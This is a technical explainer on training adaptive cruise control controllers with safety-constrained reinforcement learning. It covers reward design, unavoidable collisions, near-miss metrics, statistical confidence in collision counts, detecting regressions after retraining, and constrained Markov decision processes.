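# Safety-constrained reinforcement learning for adaptive cruise control: how collisions are measured and what continual learning changes

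## Adaptive cruise control as a learning problem

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) is a driver-assistance system that keeps a car at the speed the driver sets and slows it when needed to keep a safe distance from the car ahead. It controls the throttle and brakes but not the steering. A camera and a radar detect slower traffic, as James (2026) explains in *The Tech Behind Your Car's Adaptive Cruise Control*. Engineers can write the control rule by hand, but researchers have also trained controllers by reinforcement learning, in which software learns a rule by trial and error, usually in a simulator. A learned rule can balance comfort, speed and distance in ways that engineers did not specify, but they cannot check that it brakes in time simply by reading it. Some researchers therefore train the controller under a limit on expected collisions, and others add a safety filter that replaces unsafe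 actions before the car carries them out.

ISO's *Intelligent transport systems*, the draft fourth edition of the international ACC standard, describes a system that speeds up and slows down a car on highways closed to pedestrians and non-motorised vehicles. The full-speed-range type tries to stop behind a vehicle it is already tracking, but only "within its limited deceleration capabilities", and the system need not react to stationary or slow-moving objects. So if a car runs into a stopped lorry with ACC switched on, the system may still meet the standard. Researchers train on even simpler versions of the task, often with just one straight lane and one car ahead.

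### State, action and reward

The controlled car is the ego vehicle, and the car directly in front of it is the lead vehicle. Several times a second the controller receives a few numbers, the state, and returns another, the action. Dagdanov, Durmus and Ure (2022), in *Self-Improving Safety Performance of Reinforcement Learning Based Driving with Black-Box Verification Algorithms*, use a typical state of five numbers:

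- the ego vehicle's speed, from 10 to 40 m/s
- its acceleration, from −4 to 4 m/s²
- its jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, from −8 to 8 m/s³
- the gap to the lead vehicle, from 10 to 120 m
- the relative speed of the two cars, from −40 to 40 m/s

Their action is one number between −1 and 1. Positive values open the throttle and negative values press the brake. *SAINT-ACC* (Das and Won, 2021) instead trains two learning agents to adjust both the gap between vehicles and the settings of a driving-safety model.

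Dagdanov and colleagues use a small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units as the policy, the rule that turns a state into an action. After each action, the simulator moves both cars forward by a tenth of a second and returns a score, called the reward. One simulated drive, called an episode, lasts 250 steps (25 seconds) or ends early in a collision. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to make the actions that led to more reward more likely. The policy is discouraged from crashing only because crashes lower the reward, so the details of the reward matter a good deal.

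On every step without a collision, Dagdanov and colleagues compute

reward = headway term − 0.5 × jerk + 5 × (speed ÷ maximum speed)

and on a collision the reward is −10. The headway term depends on time headway, the gap divided by the ego vehicle's speed. From 0.8 to 2.0 seconds the term equals the headway, so following two seconds behind earns 2 points. Above 2.0 seconds it flips to minus the headway, and below 0.8 seconds it is minus one divided by the headway. (The published formula uses jerk with its sign, which would reward stamping on the brake. The accompanying text describes a penalty for any jerk, so the sensible reading is its absolute size.)

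The three aims compete with one another. If the maximum speed is 40 m/s, the top of the listed range, a car driving at 30 m/s two seconds behind its leader receives 5.75 points a step. Closing the gap to one second lowers this to 4.75, which is still more than the 4.5 it would receive by slowing to 20 m/s and keeping the full two seconds. Even half a second behind, well inside the penalty zone, a car at 30 m/s receives 1.75 points a step, so the reward for tailgating is lower than for good following but still positive.

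The comfort penalty also discourages braking. Going from no braking to the full 4 m/s² adds up to 20 points in jerk penalties, whether the policy does it quickly or slowly, which is twice the penalty for a crash. This reward deters collisions mainly because a crash ends the episode, so the policy stops collecting points. The training algorithm also discounts future reward by 5% a step, so a point received five seconds from now counts for about 8% of a point received now. At that discount, the future reward lost in a crash is roughly 115 points for the car cruising at 30 m/s, far more than the explicit penalty of 10.

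Other researchers choose quite different weights. The reward in *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow* (2026) subtracts 50 points for a collision and includes terms for jerk and time-to-collision (the gap divided by the closing speed). In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) give up to 10 points a step for gentle control, and subtract 2,000 for a collision and 800 for falling more than 200 m behind. The comfort mode in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) subtracts the square of jerk, which penalizes harsh changes disproportionately, and gives speed less weight than the fast mode does. Dagdanov and colleagues found their weights by experiment, and there seems to be no other obvious way to decide how many points to subtract for a crash. This is one reason to use constrained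 training, which sets a separate limit on collisions instead of weighing them against comfort.

### The Intelligent Driver Model

The standard hand-written comparison is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). In 2000 Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used it to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. It gives the car's acceleration directly:

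acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (G/g)²]

G = g₀ + vT + vw / (2√(ab))

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the speed its driver wants, g the actual gap and w the closing speed. The maximum acceleration is a, and b is a comfortable rate of braking. The first two terms in the square brackets describe an open road, where the car accelerates at a from standstill and eases off as it nears v₀. The exponent is a setting, and both groups use 4. The last term, for braking, grows as g falls below the desired gap G.

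The desired gap has three parts. The first, g₀, is the space left between stationary cars. The second, vT, is the distance the car covers in a fixed time headway T, so faster cars keep a larger gap. The third grows with closing speed and makes the car brake early for slow traffic. Treiber and colleagues set T to 1.6 s, a to 0.73 m/s² and b to 1.67 m/s² to resemble everyday driving. Dagdanov and colleagues use a brisker car, with T = 1.5 s, a = 4 m/s², b = 2 m/s² and g₀ = 3 m.

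Treiber and colleagues describe the IDM as collision-free. To stop before a stationary obstacle, a car must brake at a rate of at least k = v²/(2g), where v is its speed and g is the gap. At high approach speeds the IDM brakes at about k²/b, where b is the comfortable braking rate. If k is below b, the car brakes more gently than k and k rises. If k is above b, it brakes harder than k and k falls. Either way, the braking settles towards b. The argument assumes that the car can brake as hard as the formula requires, which real cars cannot always do.

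With the settings of Dagdanov and colleagues, a car travelling at its desired speed of 30 m/s and closing at 20 m/s on a leader 50 m ahead has a desired gap of 154 m. The IDM formula then gives a braking rate of about 38 m/s², nearly four times the acceleration of gravity, but Dagdanov and colleagues cap the model's braking at 4 m/s². *Robustness analysis of car-following models for full speed range ACC systems* (2019) gives similar limits from the ACC standard, ISO 15622, which fall from 5 m/s² to 3.5 m/s² as speed rises, and warns that such caps can produce instability or even collisions. A capped IDM is still a good benchmark, but its design no longer guarantees that it will avoid collisions.

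Dagdanov and colleagues also use the IDM to drive the lead vehicle in their experiments. They therefore train and test their learned policy behind a leader that moves smoothly towards a target speed, so failures that occur only behind an erratic driver are unlikely to appear.

### Crashes that no controller could avoid

Some episodes end in a collision whatever the policy does, and for the simplest case a few lines of algebra pick them out. Suppose the lead vehicle holds a constant speed. The ego vehicle is closing on it at w metres per second from a gap of g metres, and it can brake at no more than B m/s². Under full braking the closing speed falls by B every second, so it reaches zero after w/B seconds. Its average over that time is w/2. The gap therefore shrinks by w/2 × w/B, and the cars stay apart only if

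g > w² / (2B)

No action avoids a collision better than full braking, since gentler braking leaves the ego vehicle further forward at every later moment. The states in which full braking still leads to a collision make up the unavoidable-collision set. Kresse and colleagues call this the losing set and give the same boundary for their own ACC task. They took that task from *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024), which describes ACC as a common benchmark for proving neural-network controllers safe.

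At a closing speed of 20 m/s, a car that can brake at 4 m/s² needs a gap of more than 50 m to avoid hitting the car ahead. If it starts full braking at 49 m, it hits that car 4.3 seconds later at just under 3 m/s. The mistake and the collision are then 43 simulator steps apart. With a 5% discount per step, the crash carries only about 11% of its full weight at the moment when braking would have prevented it. This delay is a large part of why the task is hard to learn from a score.

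The formula's result depends heavily on the braking limit B, and researchers do not agree on its value. Regulators have also had to choose one. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, a more capable system than ACC that also steers. It requires the system to avoid hitting a slower vehicle that cuts in visibly and holds its speed, provided the time-to-collision exceeds w/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s. Multiplying both sides by the closing speed gives the inequality above with B set to 6 m/s², plus the distance the cars close in 0.35 seconds of delay.

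| Braking limit | Where it applies | Gap needed at a closing speed of 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m/s² | ISO 15622 bound at high speed | 57 m |
| 4 m/s² | cap on the IDM in Dagdanov and colleagues | 50 m |
| 6 m/s² | cut-in rule of the United Nations | 33 m, or 40 m with the delay |
| 8 m/s² | a hard stop on a dry road | 25 m |
| 100 m/s² | benchmark in Kresse and colleagues | 2 m |

A crash from a 40 m gap is therefore unavoidable at 4 m/s² but avoidable at 8 m/s². The last row is unrealistic for a car, since 100 m/s² is about ten times the acceleration of gravity. That benchmark is a clean test of a proof method, but a controller that is safe in it may follow far too closely for a real road.

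One car can even have two braking limits. *Impact of Acceleration/deceleration Limits on the String Stability of Adaptive Cruise Control* (2021) reports that commercial ACC systems restrict their braking to less than the brakes can deliver, especially at high speed. In one of its cases, the restricted system failed to brake in time, and the driver had to take over at 10 m/s with the gap already unsafe. The ACC could not have prevented a crash in that situation, but harder braking quite possibly could have.

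The choice also affects collision counts in simulation. Dagdanov and colleagues draw their first training scenarios uniformly from the ranges listed earlier. If the lead vehicle keeps its speed and the ego vehicle can brake at up to 4 m/s², the ego vehicle can avoid a crash from a starting gap of 10 m only if the closing speed is below about 9 m/s. Above 31 m/s, even the largest gap, 120 m, is too short. Unless researchers exclude such starts, a raw count will include crashes that no policy could have prevented.

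The constant-speed formula underestimates the gap needed when the leader brakes. In *Perspectives on an ALKS model in SUMO*, Alms, Couéraud and Wagner (2024) set out the safety conditions behind several traffic models. In the basic version, the gap must cover the follower's braking distance, plus the distance it travels during its reaction time, minus the leader's braking distance. If two cars are travelling at 30 m/s, the reaction time is one second and both brake equally hard, the follower needs a gap of 30 m. If the leader can brake at 8 m/s² and the follower's ACC at only 4 m/s², it needs 86 m. The constant-speed formula gives zero in both cases because the cars start at the same speed.

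### Retraining and its side effects

A trained policy usually still fails in some situations, and an obvious response is to find those failures and train it more. Continual learning means training the same policy in successive rounds on new data or scenarios. Dagdanov and colleagues, for example, train a policy, search for scenarios in which it comes close to crashing, store those in a library, and resume training from the existing weights with the library added.

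One set of weights produces the action in every state, so an adjustment that fixes late braking at short gaps may also change what the car does at long ones. Kresse and colleagues object to retraining in general because it alters the policy globally and so may introduce new failures. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier ability through training on new material. A regression is a single scenario that the policy handled safely before an update and unsafely after it.

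Replay, the usual remedy, means mixing earlier training material into later rounds. Dagdanov and colleagues do something close to it by drawing half of the later scenarios from the original uniform distribution and half from the library. Kresse and colleagues use a stricter form in one of their comparison methods. They record 100,000 safe steps from the original controller, use its actions as training targets, and fill half of every training batch with these steps. The first approach makes the policy revisit old situations but leaves it free to act differently there. The second trains it to repeat the original controller's actions, which should protect old behaviour better but may also preserve actions that were safe only by luck.

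Retraining can reduce a policy's total collisions while causing new ones in scenarios it previously handled safely. Suppose a policy collides in 100 of 1,000 test scenarios before retraining and in 60 of the same 1,000 afterward. All 60 may be scenarios where it also collided before. Or only 35 may be, in which case retraining fixed 65 scenarios and caused collisions in 25 others. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing results scenario by scenario.

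Researchers working on learned ACC need to decide how to measure collisions, because the count depends on the scenarios they draw and the braking limit they assume. They also need to find out whether repeated retraining lowers that count without making the controller worse in situations it already handled.

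## How collisions and near-misses are counted

Researchers calculate collision rates in different ways, which can reverse the ranking of two systems. Some count every contact, while others count only contacts that the ego vehicle caused or that better braking would have prevented. They then divide the count by the number of episodes, hours or kilometres.

*Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) uses two language models to write traffic scenarios that cause a simulated car to crash. The method caused a collision in 91% of its scenarios, against 79% for PAFOT, which searches with a genetic algorithm. But PAFOT caused more collisions per simulated hour, 179 against 136, although PAFOT's results varied much more from run to run. These figures are not comparable to accident rates in ordinary traffic, because both methods look for crashes on purpose.

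### Collisions, distance and violations

In a simulator, collisions are easiest to report per episode. Suppose a policy crashes in 10 of 1,000 episodes, a rate of 1%. If each episode lasts about 25 seconds and the car drives at 30 m/s, the test covers roughly 750 km, and the rate is about 13 collisions per 1,000 km. A policy that drives at 15 m/s and also crashes 10 times has the same rate per episode but twice the rate per kilometre.

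A policy can also avoid collisions by hardly driving at all. *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that in the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a benchmark for simulated traffic, a policy that stands still has a collision rate of zero without being safe. One remedy is to label such drives separately. *AgentDrive* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2026) sorts simulated drives into four categories: two safe, one unsafe and one "inefficient". For ACC, reporting the average speed next to the collision count would probably be enough.

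In some benchmarks, the score also depends on who caused the collision. nuPlan, a planning benchmark that Luo and colleagues discuss, sets a drive's whole score to zero after any at-fault collision, whether at walking pace or motorway speed. In a simulator with one lane and two cars, fault is rarely in doubt because the ego vehicle can only hit the car ahead. But there is no car behind the ego vehicle, so the simulator cannot record the crashes that needless hard braking would cause.

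Collisions during training need to be counted separately from later ones. The policy changes with every update and often tries random actions, so a training total mixes the mistakes of many policies. That total is very important if the controller learns in a real car. If researchers train the controller in a simulator and then freeze it, only the collisions afterwards reflect the controller that people would use. Limiting expected cost does not rule out collisions in either phase. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* that such limits, like penalties, can still permit violations, especially early in training.

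A constraint violation is a step or an episode in which the controller breaks a stated limit, such as a minimum gap. It matters whether researchers count steps or episodes. If 1% of steps are violations in a test of 1,000 episodes with 250 steps each, the controller may have been too close throughout 10 episodes or briefly in every episode. A controller with a safety filter can also finish its tests with no collisions but many violations, so neither the collision count nor the violation count can replace the other.

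### The scenario distribution

Dagdanov and colleagues want to estimate the probability that a scenario drawn from a base distribution scores at or below a danger threshold. That probability depends on the base distribution as well as the policy. Suppose a policy crashes in 20% of sharp cut-ins and in 0.1% of ordinary following episodes. Its collision rate is about 10% if half of the test scenarios are cut-ins, but about 0.3% if one in a hundred is.

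Even a perfect controller will have collisions if some starts lie in the unavoidable-collision set. Suppose a researcher draws both cars' speeds uniformly between 10 and 40 m/s and the gap uniformly between 10 and 120 m, and the lead vehicle then holds its speed. About 5.6% of these starts lie in that set at a braking limit of 4 m/s², and about 1.9% at 8 m/s². A published collision rate of 6% could therefore come from a nearly perfect controller or, if the researcher excluded such starts, from a poor one.

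Directed searches deliberately favor test scenarios in which failures are more likely. The share of tests that end in failure is therefore not the failure rate for ordinary driving, unless researchers weight each failure by how likely its scenario is to occur there.

### Avoidable collisions and impact speed

The avoidable-collision rate is the number of collisions in scenarios where some permitted controller could have avoided one, divided by the number of such scenarios. It excludes scenarios that start with a collision already unavoidable, which would keep the rate above zero even for a perfect controller. In a one-lane simulator where the lead vehicle does not react to the car behind it, a researcher can identify these scenarios exactly by replaying each one with full braking from the first step. If the cars still collide, no policy could have prevented it.

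Suppose a policy crashes in 100 of 1,000 starts from the distribution above. At a braking limit of 4 m/s², about 56 of those crashes were unavoidable, which leaves 44 avoidable crashes in 944 scenarios, or 4.7%. At a limit of 8 m/s², only 19 were unavoidable, and the rate is 81 in 981, or 8.3%. An avoidable-collision rate should therefore be reported with the braking limit used to calculate it.

Ghazal and colleagues use a rougher test. They call a collision avoidable if, at any sampled moment in the two seconds before it, the car had either 5 m of free space to one side or enough clear road ahead to stop with 1.5 m to spare when braking at 6.5 m/s². They chose these values themselves and describe the result as a proxy. By this test, 40% of their method's collisions were avoidable in one setup and 80% in another, where the car under test followed a different speed policy.

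The proxy suits ACC badly. ACC cannot steer, so it cannot use free space to the side. The stopping rule also treats the vehicle ahead as stationary. If a car at 30 m/s runs into a leader at a steady 10 m/s without ever braking, the gap two seconds before impact is 40 m. A complete stop would need about 71 m, so the proxy classes the crash as unavoidable unless there is room to the side. But the car only had to slow to its leader's speed, which takes 31 m of gap at 6.5 m/s².

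Regulators need a similar distinction, because they require automated vehicles to prevent the crashes that a good driver would prevent. Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022), in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, propose using fuzzy logic, which replaces a sharp line between safe and unsafe with a scale from 0 to 1. Whether a crash counts as avoidable depends on the modelled driver as well as on the brakes, because a driver who reacts gradually brakes earlier than one who waits for an emergency, and so can prevent more crashes.

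Collision counts also leave out how hard the cars hit. The car in the earlier example, which began full braking a metre too late, hits the car ahead at just under 3 m/s. If it never brakes, it hits at 20 m/s. Each counts as one collision, but the unbraked crash has 50 times the energy because energy grows with the square of speed. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (Laughter, 2026) measures severity as the closing speed at contact, which a simulator can record with no extra work. A collision rate alone would not show that a retrained policy has improved a good deal if it crashes as often as before but at a quarter of the speed.

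### Three measures of a near-miss

Collisions are rare once a controller is any good, so researchers also count close calls. Salah, Li and Wang (2026), in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, describe a hierarchy that traffic researchers commonly use. Interactions are ordinary encounters between road users. Conflicts are interactions that approach a collision. Near-misses are conflicts severe enough to deserve review, and researchers usually pick them out with a threshold on some numerical measure. Three simple measures cover most of the work on ACC. With v for the ego vehicle's speed, w for the closing speed and g for the gap, they are:

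- time-to-collision (TTC) = g / w, the time until contact if both cars hold their speed
- time headway = g / v, the time the ego vehicle needs to reach the point where its leader's rear bumper is now
- required deceleration = w² / (2g), the constant braking that just avoids contact if the leader holds its speed

The gap is the distance from the follower's front bumper to the leader's rear bumper. *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles* (Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues, 2025) calculates it by subtracting the leader's length from the distance between the two front ends. The paper sets time-to-collision (TTC) to infinity whenever the follower is no faster than its leader. Required deceleration is zero in the same situations.

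These measures can give very different results. The last column of the table shows the outcome if the lead vehicle suddenly braked at 6 m/s² and the ego vehicle braked equally hard one second later. That deceleration and delay are the central values in Laughter's study.

| State | Ego speed, lead speed, gap | TTC | Time headway | Required deceleration | Impact speed if the leader brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
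| Closing in | 30 m/s, 25 m/s, 20 m | 4.0 s | 0.67 s | 0.6 m/s² | 11 m/s |
| Tailgating | 30 m/s, 30 m/s, 10 m | infinite | 0.33 s | 0 | 6 m/s |
| Slow traffic ahead | 30 m/s, 10 m/s, 60 m | 3.0 s | 2.0 s | 3.3 m/s² | 21 m/s |

The tailgating car is 10 m behind another car at 108 km/h, and if the car ahead brakes hard, they collide about two seconds later. Of the three measures, only headway shows this danger, because the TTC is not finite and the required braking is zero. With slow traffic ahead, headway is the measure that does not show the danger. Two seconds looks comfortable, but the car needs to brake at 3.3 m/s² immediately. If it waits half a second, it needs 4 m/s², which is the most that some ACC systems can deliver.

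The tailgating problem is common on real roads. Laughter analysed 745,540 moments of car-following on a Chinese expressway and found that TTC was infinite in 51.2% of them. The study estimated that 7.6% of those infinite-TTC moments would have ended in a collision if the leader had braked hard. The estimate assumes a reaction time and describes hypothetical emergencies, not actual crashes, but it shows how much risk TTC leaves out.

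Combining measures helps. Yao and Luo (2026), in *SEIDM*, divide the risk assessment between TTC, with a threshold of 2.7 s, and headway, with a threshold of 1.6 s. They use the worse of the two ratios, blend them when they are close, and treat any result above 1 as dangerous. Tailgating scores 4.8 and closing in scores 2.4, which seems right. Slow traffic ahead scores only 0.9, which counts as safe, even though the car must begin braking hard within half a second. Neither TTC nor headway depends directly on the brakes.

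Researchers can compare required deceleration with the deceleration the car can deliver, which varies with the road. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *VLM-CASE* that snow can cut tyre grip by half or more. They argue that safety limits cautious enough for ice make driving on dry asphalt impractical, while limits meant for dry asphalt are unsafe on ice. A required deceleration of 3.3 m/s² is moderate on a dry road but may exceed the available grip on snow.

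### The fuzzy safety measure

*Fuzzy Surrogate Safety Metrics for real-time assessment of rear-end collision risk* (2020), by Mattas and others, offers two graded measures. The critical one is for imminent danger. The proactive one, PFS, also covers situations such as tailgating, where nothing is about to happen but the gap would be too short in an emergency. Mattas, Lucas-Alba and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Car-Follow Using an Inertia-Oriented Driving Technique*, set out its formula, which starts from two distances:

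unsafe distance = vτ + v² / (2b) − u² / (2c)

safe distance = vτ + v² / (2a) − u² / (2c) + 2 m

Here v is the ego vehicle's speed, u the lead vehicle's speed and τ the reaction time. The ego vehicle's comfortable braking is a, its hardest braking is b, and the lead vehicle's hardest braking is c. Both formulas give the gap the ego vehicle needs if the lead vehicle makes an emergency stop. The unsafe distance assumes the ego vehicle brakes as hard as it can, while the safe distance assumes it brakes comfortably.

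PFS depends on the gap between the cars minus a 2 m margin. It is 1 when this distance is below the unsafe distance, 0 when it is above the safe distance, and falls linearly in between. For two cars at 30 m/s, with a reaction time of 1 s, maximum braking of 6 m/s² for both and comfortable braking of 4 m/s², the unsafe distance is 30 m and the safe distance is 69.5 m. The tailgating car at 10 m scores 1, and a car at 60 m, the familiar two-second gap, scores about 0.3.

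With the same settings, all three states in the table score 1. PFS therefore detects the danger that TTC misses but does not rank states that are already dangerous. It also depends on four assumed values, and its score for a two-second gap would fall to zero if the comfortable braking rate were 5 m/s² instead of 4. A near-miss count based on PFS means little unless the researchers publish these values.

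### Choosing a TTC threshold

Researchers count a near-miss when TTC falls below a chosen threshold, and they take their thresholds from different sources. Laughter collects three thresholds from earlier studies: 1.25 s for weaving sections (stretches where traffic streams merge and separate), 1.5 s for predicting conflicts in real time, and 4 s for measuring severity over time. Salah and colleagues also give 1.5 s as a common choice. Yao and Luo take their 2.7 s threshold from JT/T 883, a Chinese standard for commercial vehicles.

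None of these thresholds comes from the braking limit of an ACC system. Required deceleration equals the closing speed divided by twice the TTC, so the same TTC is more dangerous at a higher closing speed. At a TTC of 1.5 s, a car closing at 5 m/s needs to brake at 1.7 m/s², and one closing at 20 m/s needs to brake at 6.7 m/s². The last column below gives the highest closing speed at which braking at 4 m/s² can prevent contact if it begins at the threshold.

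| TTC threshold | Where it comes from | Highest closing speed that 4 m/s² can handle |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 s | studies of weaving sections | 10 m/s |
| 1.5 s | real-time conflict prediction | 12 m/s |
| 2.7 s | Chinese commercial-vehicle standard | 22 m/s |
| 4 s | studies of severity over time | 32 m/s |
| closing speed / 12 + 0.35 s | UN cut-in rule | 8.4 m/s |

With a time-to-collision threshold of 1.5 s, a car closing at 15 m/s can already be certain to crash before it counts as a near-miss. A threshold of 4 s includes many gentle approaches that any working controller handles. A study using the higher threshold will report more near-misses from the same drives, so the two counts are not comparable.

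The time-to-collision threshold in the UN cut-in rule rises with closing speed, from about 0.5 s at 2 m/s to 3.7 s at 40 m/s. According to Ciuffo, a researcher at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the rule applies once the other vehicle is 30 cm inside the lane. A threshold of this form would also work for near-misses, but researchers would need to replace the 6 m/s² braking rate it assumes with their own car's braking limit.

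### The worst moment and the time at risk

An episode has hundreds of TTC values, which researchers must reduce to one. Dagdanov and colleagues use the lowest, which suits a search that minimizes a single number but has three weaknesses as a measure of safety. First, the lowest value may occur at the start, before the policy has done anything. For example, a car that begins 10 m behind its leader and closes at 30 m/s starts with a TTC of a third of a second. Second, every collision ends with a TTC of zero, so the minimum cannot distinguish a light touch from a severe crash. Third, a single noisy reading can determine the score for a whole drive.

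The main alternative to recording the minimum time-to-collision (TTC) is time-exposed TTC, which adds up the time spent below a threshold. Time-integrated TTC also weights that time by how far TTC fell below the threshold. For example, suppose the threshold is 2 s. In one drive, TTC dips once to 1.2 s and stays below the threshold for 0.3 s. In another, the car approaches the car ahead ten times, and each time TTC falls to 1.6 s and stays below the threshold for 1 s. The first drive is worse by minimum TTC, but the second is worse by time-exposed TTC because it spends 10 s below the threshold instead of 0.3 s.

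It is worth reporting both the minimum, which indicates how close the car came to a crash, and exposure, which indicates how it usually drives. Mattas, Lucas-Alba and colleagues, for example, tested drivers on a closed circuit before and after a one-hour course on smoother following. The average minimum TTC rose from 3.0 to 3.5 s, and PFS fell almost to zero. An improvement in both an extreme value and a general one is more convincing than an improvement in either alone, but the study had only 12 drivers and no control group.

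Luo and colleagues combine closeness and persistence in one learned score, *FutureRisk*. It starts from a required safety time that depends on reaction time, closing speed and available braking. The learned part can at most halve or double this time. In their tests, *FutureRisk* agreed with collision labels better than older measures did. Some agreement was expected, because they trained it on targets computed from actual overlaps between vehicles. It could also rank drives without collisions, which is the more useful result.

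Salah and colleagues describe extreme value theory, a statistical method for estimating crash risk from near-misses, which do not convert directly into crashes. The method fits a distribution to the most dangerous readings and extrapolates to the point of contact. This works only if crashes are the most extreme outcomes of the same process that produces near-misses, which is plausible for human drivers. But a neural network may brake correctly in almost every state and act absurdly in one small region of states, in which case its near-misses would be of little use for predicting its crashes.

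### How much a clean test proves

A collision count from a random sample needs a confidence interval. If a policy crashes in 60 of 1,000 independent episodes, its rate is 6%, with a 95% interval of about 4.7% to 7.7%. If it crashes in 40, the rate is 4%, with an interval of about 3.0% to 5.4%.

A system that has no collisions in testing may still have a collision rate above zero. If the true rate per episode is p, the chance of no collisions in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 episodes without a collision, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is therefore about 0.3%. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 collision-free episodes.

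A thousand 25-second episodes at 30 m/s are about seven hours of driving, or 750 km. Even with no collisions over that distance, the rate could still be as high as one per 250 km. That bound applies only to the distribution that the researchers sampled. One learned controller passed 1,000 simulated drives and then failed formal verification, which checks every permitted state rather than a sample.

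The observations must also be independent. Laughter's 745,540 moments come from only 1,041 vehicles, and consecutive readings from one car are nearly identical, so an interval that treated every moment as a separate observation would be far too narrow. Treating each step within a simulated episode as a separate observation would cause the same problem.

Training adds another source of chance, because each run starts from a random seed that sets the network's initial weights and the order of its experiences. Two runs of the same method can therefore produce policies that drive quite differently. Suppose five seeds give policies with collision rates of 1%, 1%, 2%, 2% and 9%, each measured over 1,000 episodes. Pooling all 5,000 episodes gives a rate of 3%, with a narrow interval of 2.5% to 3.5%, but that interval applies only to these five policies. An estimate for the method rests on just five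 observations, one per seed, and its interval runs from zero to about 7%. Narrowing it much would require more training runs rather than more test episodes.

### Counting regressions

To find regressions, researchers should run the old and new versions of a controller on the same scenarios, with the same starting states and lead-vehicle behaviour. Otherwise one version may get easier starts.

Suppose failures fall from 60 to 40 in 1,000 scenarios. Here are two ways that can happen:

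| Before and after retraining | Retraining A | Retraining B |
|---|---|---|
| Collision both times | 40 | 5 |
| Collision before, safe after (fixed) | 20 | 55 |
| Safe before, collision after (broken) | 0 | 35 |
| Safe both times | 940 | 905 |

Retraining A fixed a third of the old failures and broke nothing. Retraining B fixed over 90% of them but introduced 35 regressions.

The usual test for such data is McNemar's test, which leaves out scenarios whose result stayed the same. If retraining made no difference to the overall rate, each changed scenario would be as likely to break as to be fixed. In Retraining A, all 20 changes are fixes, and the chance of a split at least that uneven would be about 2 in a million. In Retraining B, the split is 55 to 35, and the chance would be about 4.5%. A test that ignored the pairing would give about 4% for both, badly understating the evidence for A.

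McNemar's test compares overall collision rates, however, so it can miss new collisions in individual scenarios. If 45 scenarios were fixed and 45 others broken, the test would show no change. Researchers should therefore report regressions separately, as a share of the scenarios that were safe before. For B, that share is 35 of 940, or 3.7%, with a confidence interval of about 2.7% to 5.1%. For A, it is 0 of 940, though by the rule of three the true share could be as high as about 0.3%.

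The choice of test scenarios can hide regressions completely. If researchers retest only the scenarios where the old controller collided, they cannot detect new collisions in scenarios it handled safely. If they retest the scenarios used for retraining, they measure how well the policy learned those cases, which may not show how it handles new ones. A fair test needs new scenarios, including many that the old controller handled well.

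Some changes will also be noise. If the simulator randomly varies sensor readings or the lead vehicle's behaviour, an unchanged controller can crash in a scenario on one run and avoid the crash on the next. Running the old controller twice shows how many scenarios change outcome without any retraining. Even in a simulator without randomness, a car that used to stop 10 cm short may now hit the lead vehicle at walking pace, which counts as a regression just as a new crash at 20 m/s does. Listing the impact speed for each scenario that newly ends in a collision distinguishes minor contacts from severe crashes.

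## What safety constraints guarantee in theory

With the reward that Dagdanov and colleagues use, a crash lowers the total reward of a car cruising at 30 m/s by about 125 points, mostly through lost future reward. Training maximizes the average total, so it favors a policy that gains 2.5 points by following more closely as long as the chance of crashing rises by less than two percentage points. Raising the crash penalty from 10 to 1,000 lowers that threshold to about 0.2 percentage points, but no penalty lowers it to zero. How often the trained policy crashes therefore depends on both the penalty and how much the rest of the reward favors taking risks.

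An engineer with a target collision rate has to find the right penalty for collisions by trial and error, and each trial is a full training run. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives an example from another field, in which a neural network needed a target share of its weights set to zero and tuning the penalty took seven training runs.

Sometimes no penalty for crashes makes the best policy within a safety limit score highest. For example, training might produce a fast policy that earns 100 points and crashes in 3% of episodes, a moderate one that earns 60 and crashes in 1%, and a slow one that earns 50 and never crashes. The fast policy scores best if the penalty is below about 17 points per percentage point of crashes, and the slow one scores best if it is higher. The moderate policy never scores best, although it is the best of the three for an engineer who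 will accept crashes in at most 1% of episodes. Ramirez and colleagues prove the same for the problem of minimizing cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x below a limit. Any penalty weight below 1 leads to a solution that ignores the limit, and any weight above 1 leads to one that is far stricter than necessary.

### The constrained Markov decision process

A Markov decision process is the standard model behind reinforcement learning. It consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. The constrained version adds a second score, the cost, and a limit d on its expected total:

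maximize E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d

Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, and γ is the discount factor, which is 0.95 if future rewards and costs lose 5% of their value per step. E is the average over starting scenarios, the lead vehicle's behaviour and any randomness in the policy. If the cost is 1 for a collision and 0 for everything else, and γ is 1, the expected cost is the collision rate per episode. A limit of 0.01 then means at most one collision per hundred episodes on average, however large the reward for speed.

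Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Cruise Control Based on Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write ACC in this form. The state consists of the two cars' speeds and the gap between them, and the action is the ego vehicle's desired speed at the next step. The cost rises by one amount on every step with a time-to-collision (TTC) below 4 s, and by another amount if the car crashes. The discount factor is 0.99 and the cost limit is 1. Zhao and colleagues also subtract the cost from the reward, so a crash both lowers the reward and counts toward the cost limit.

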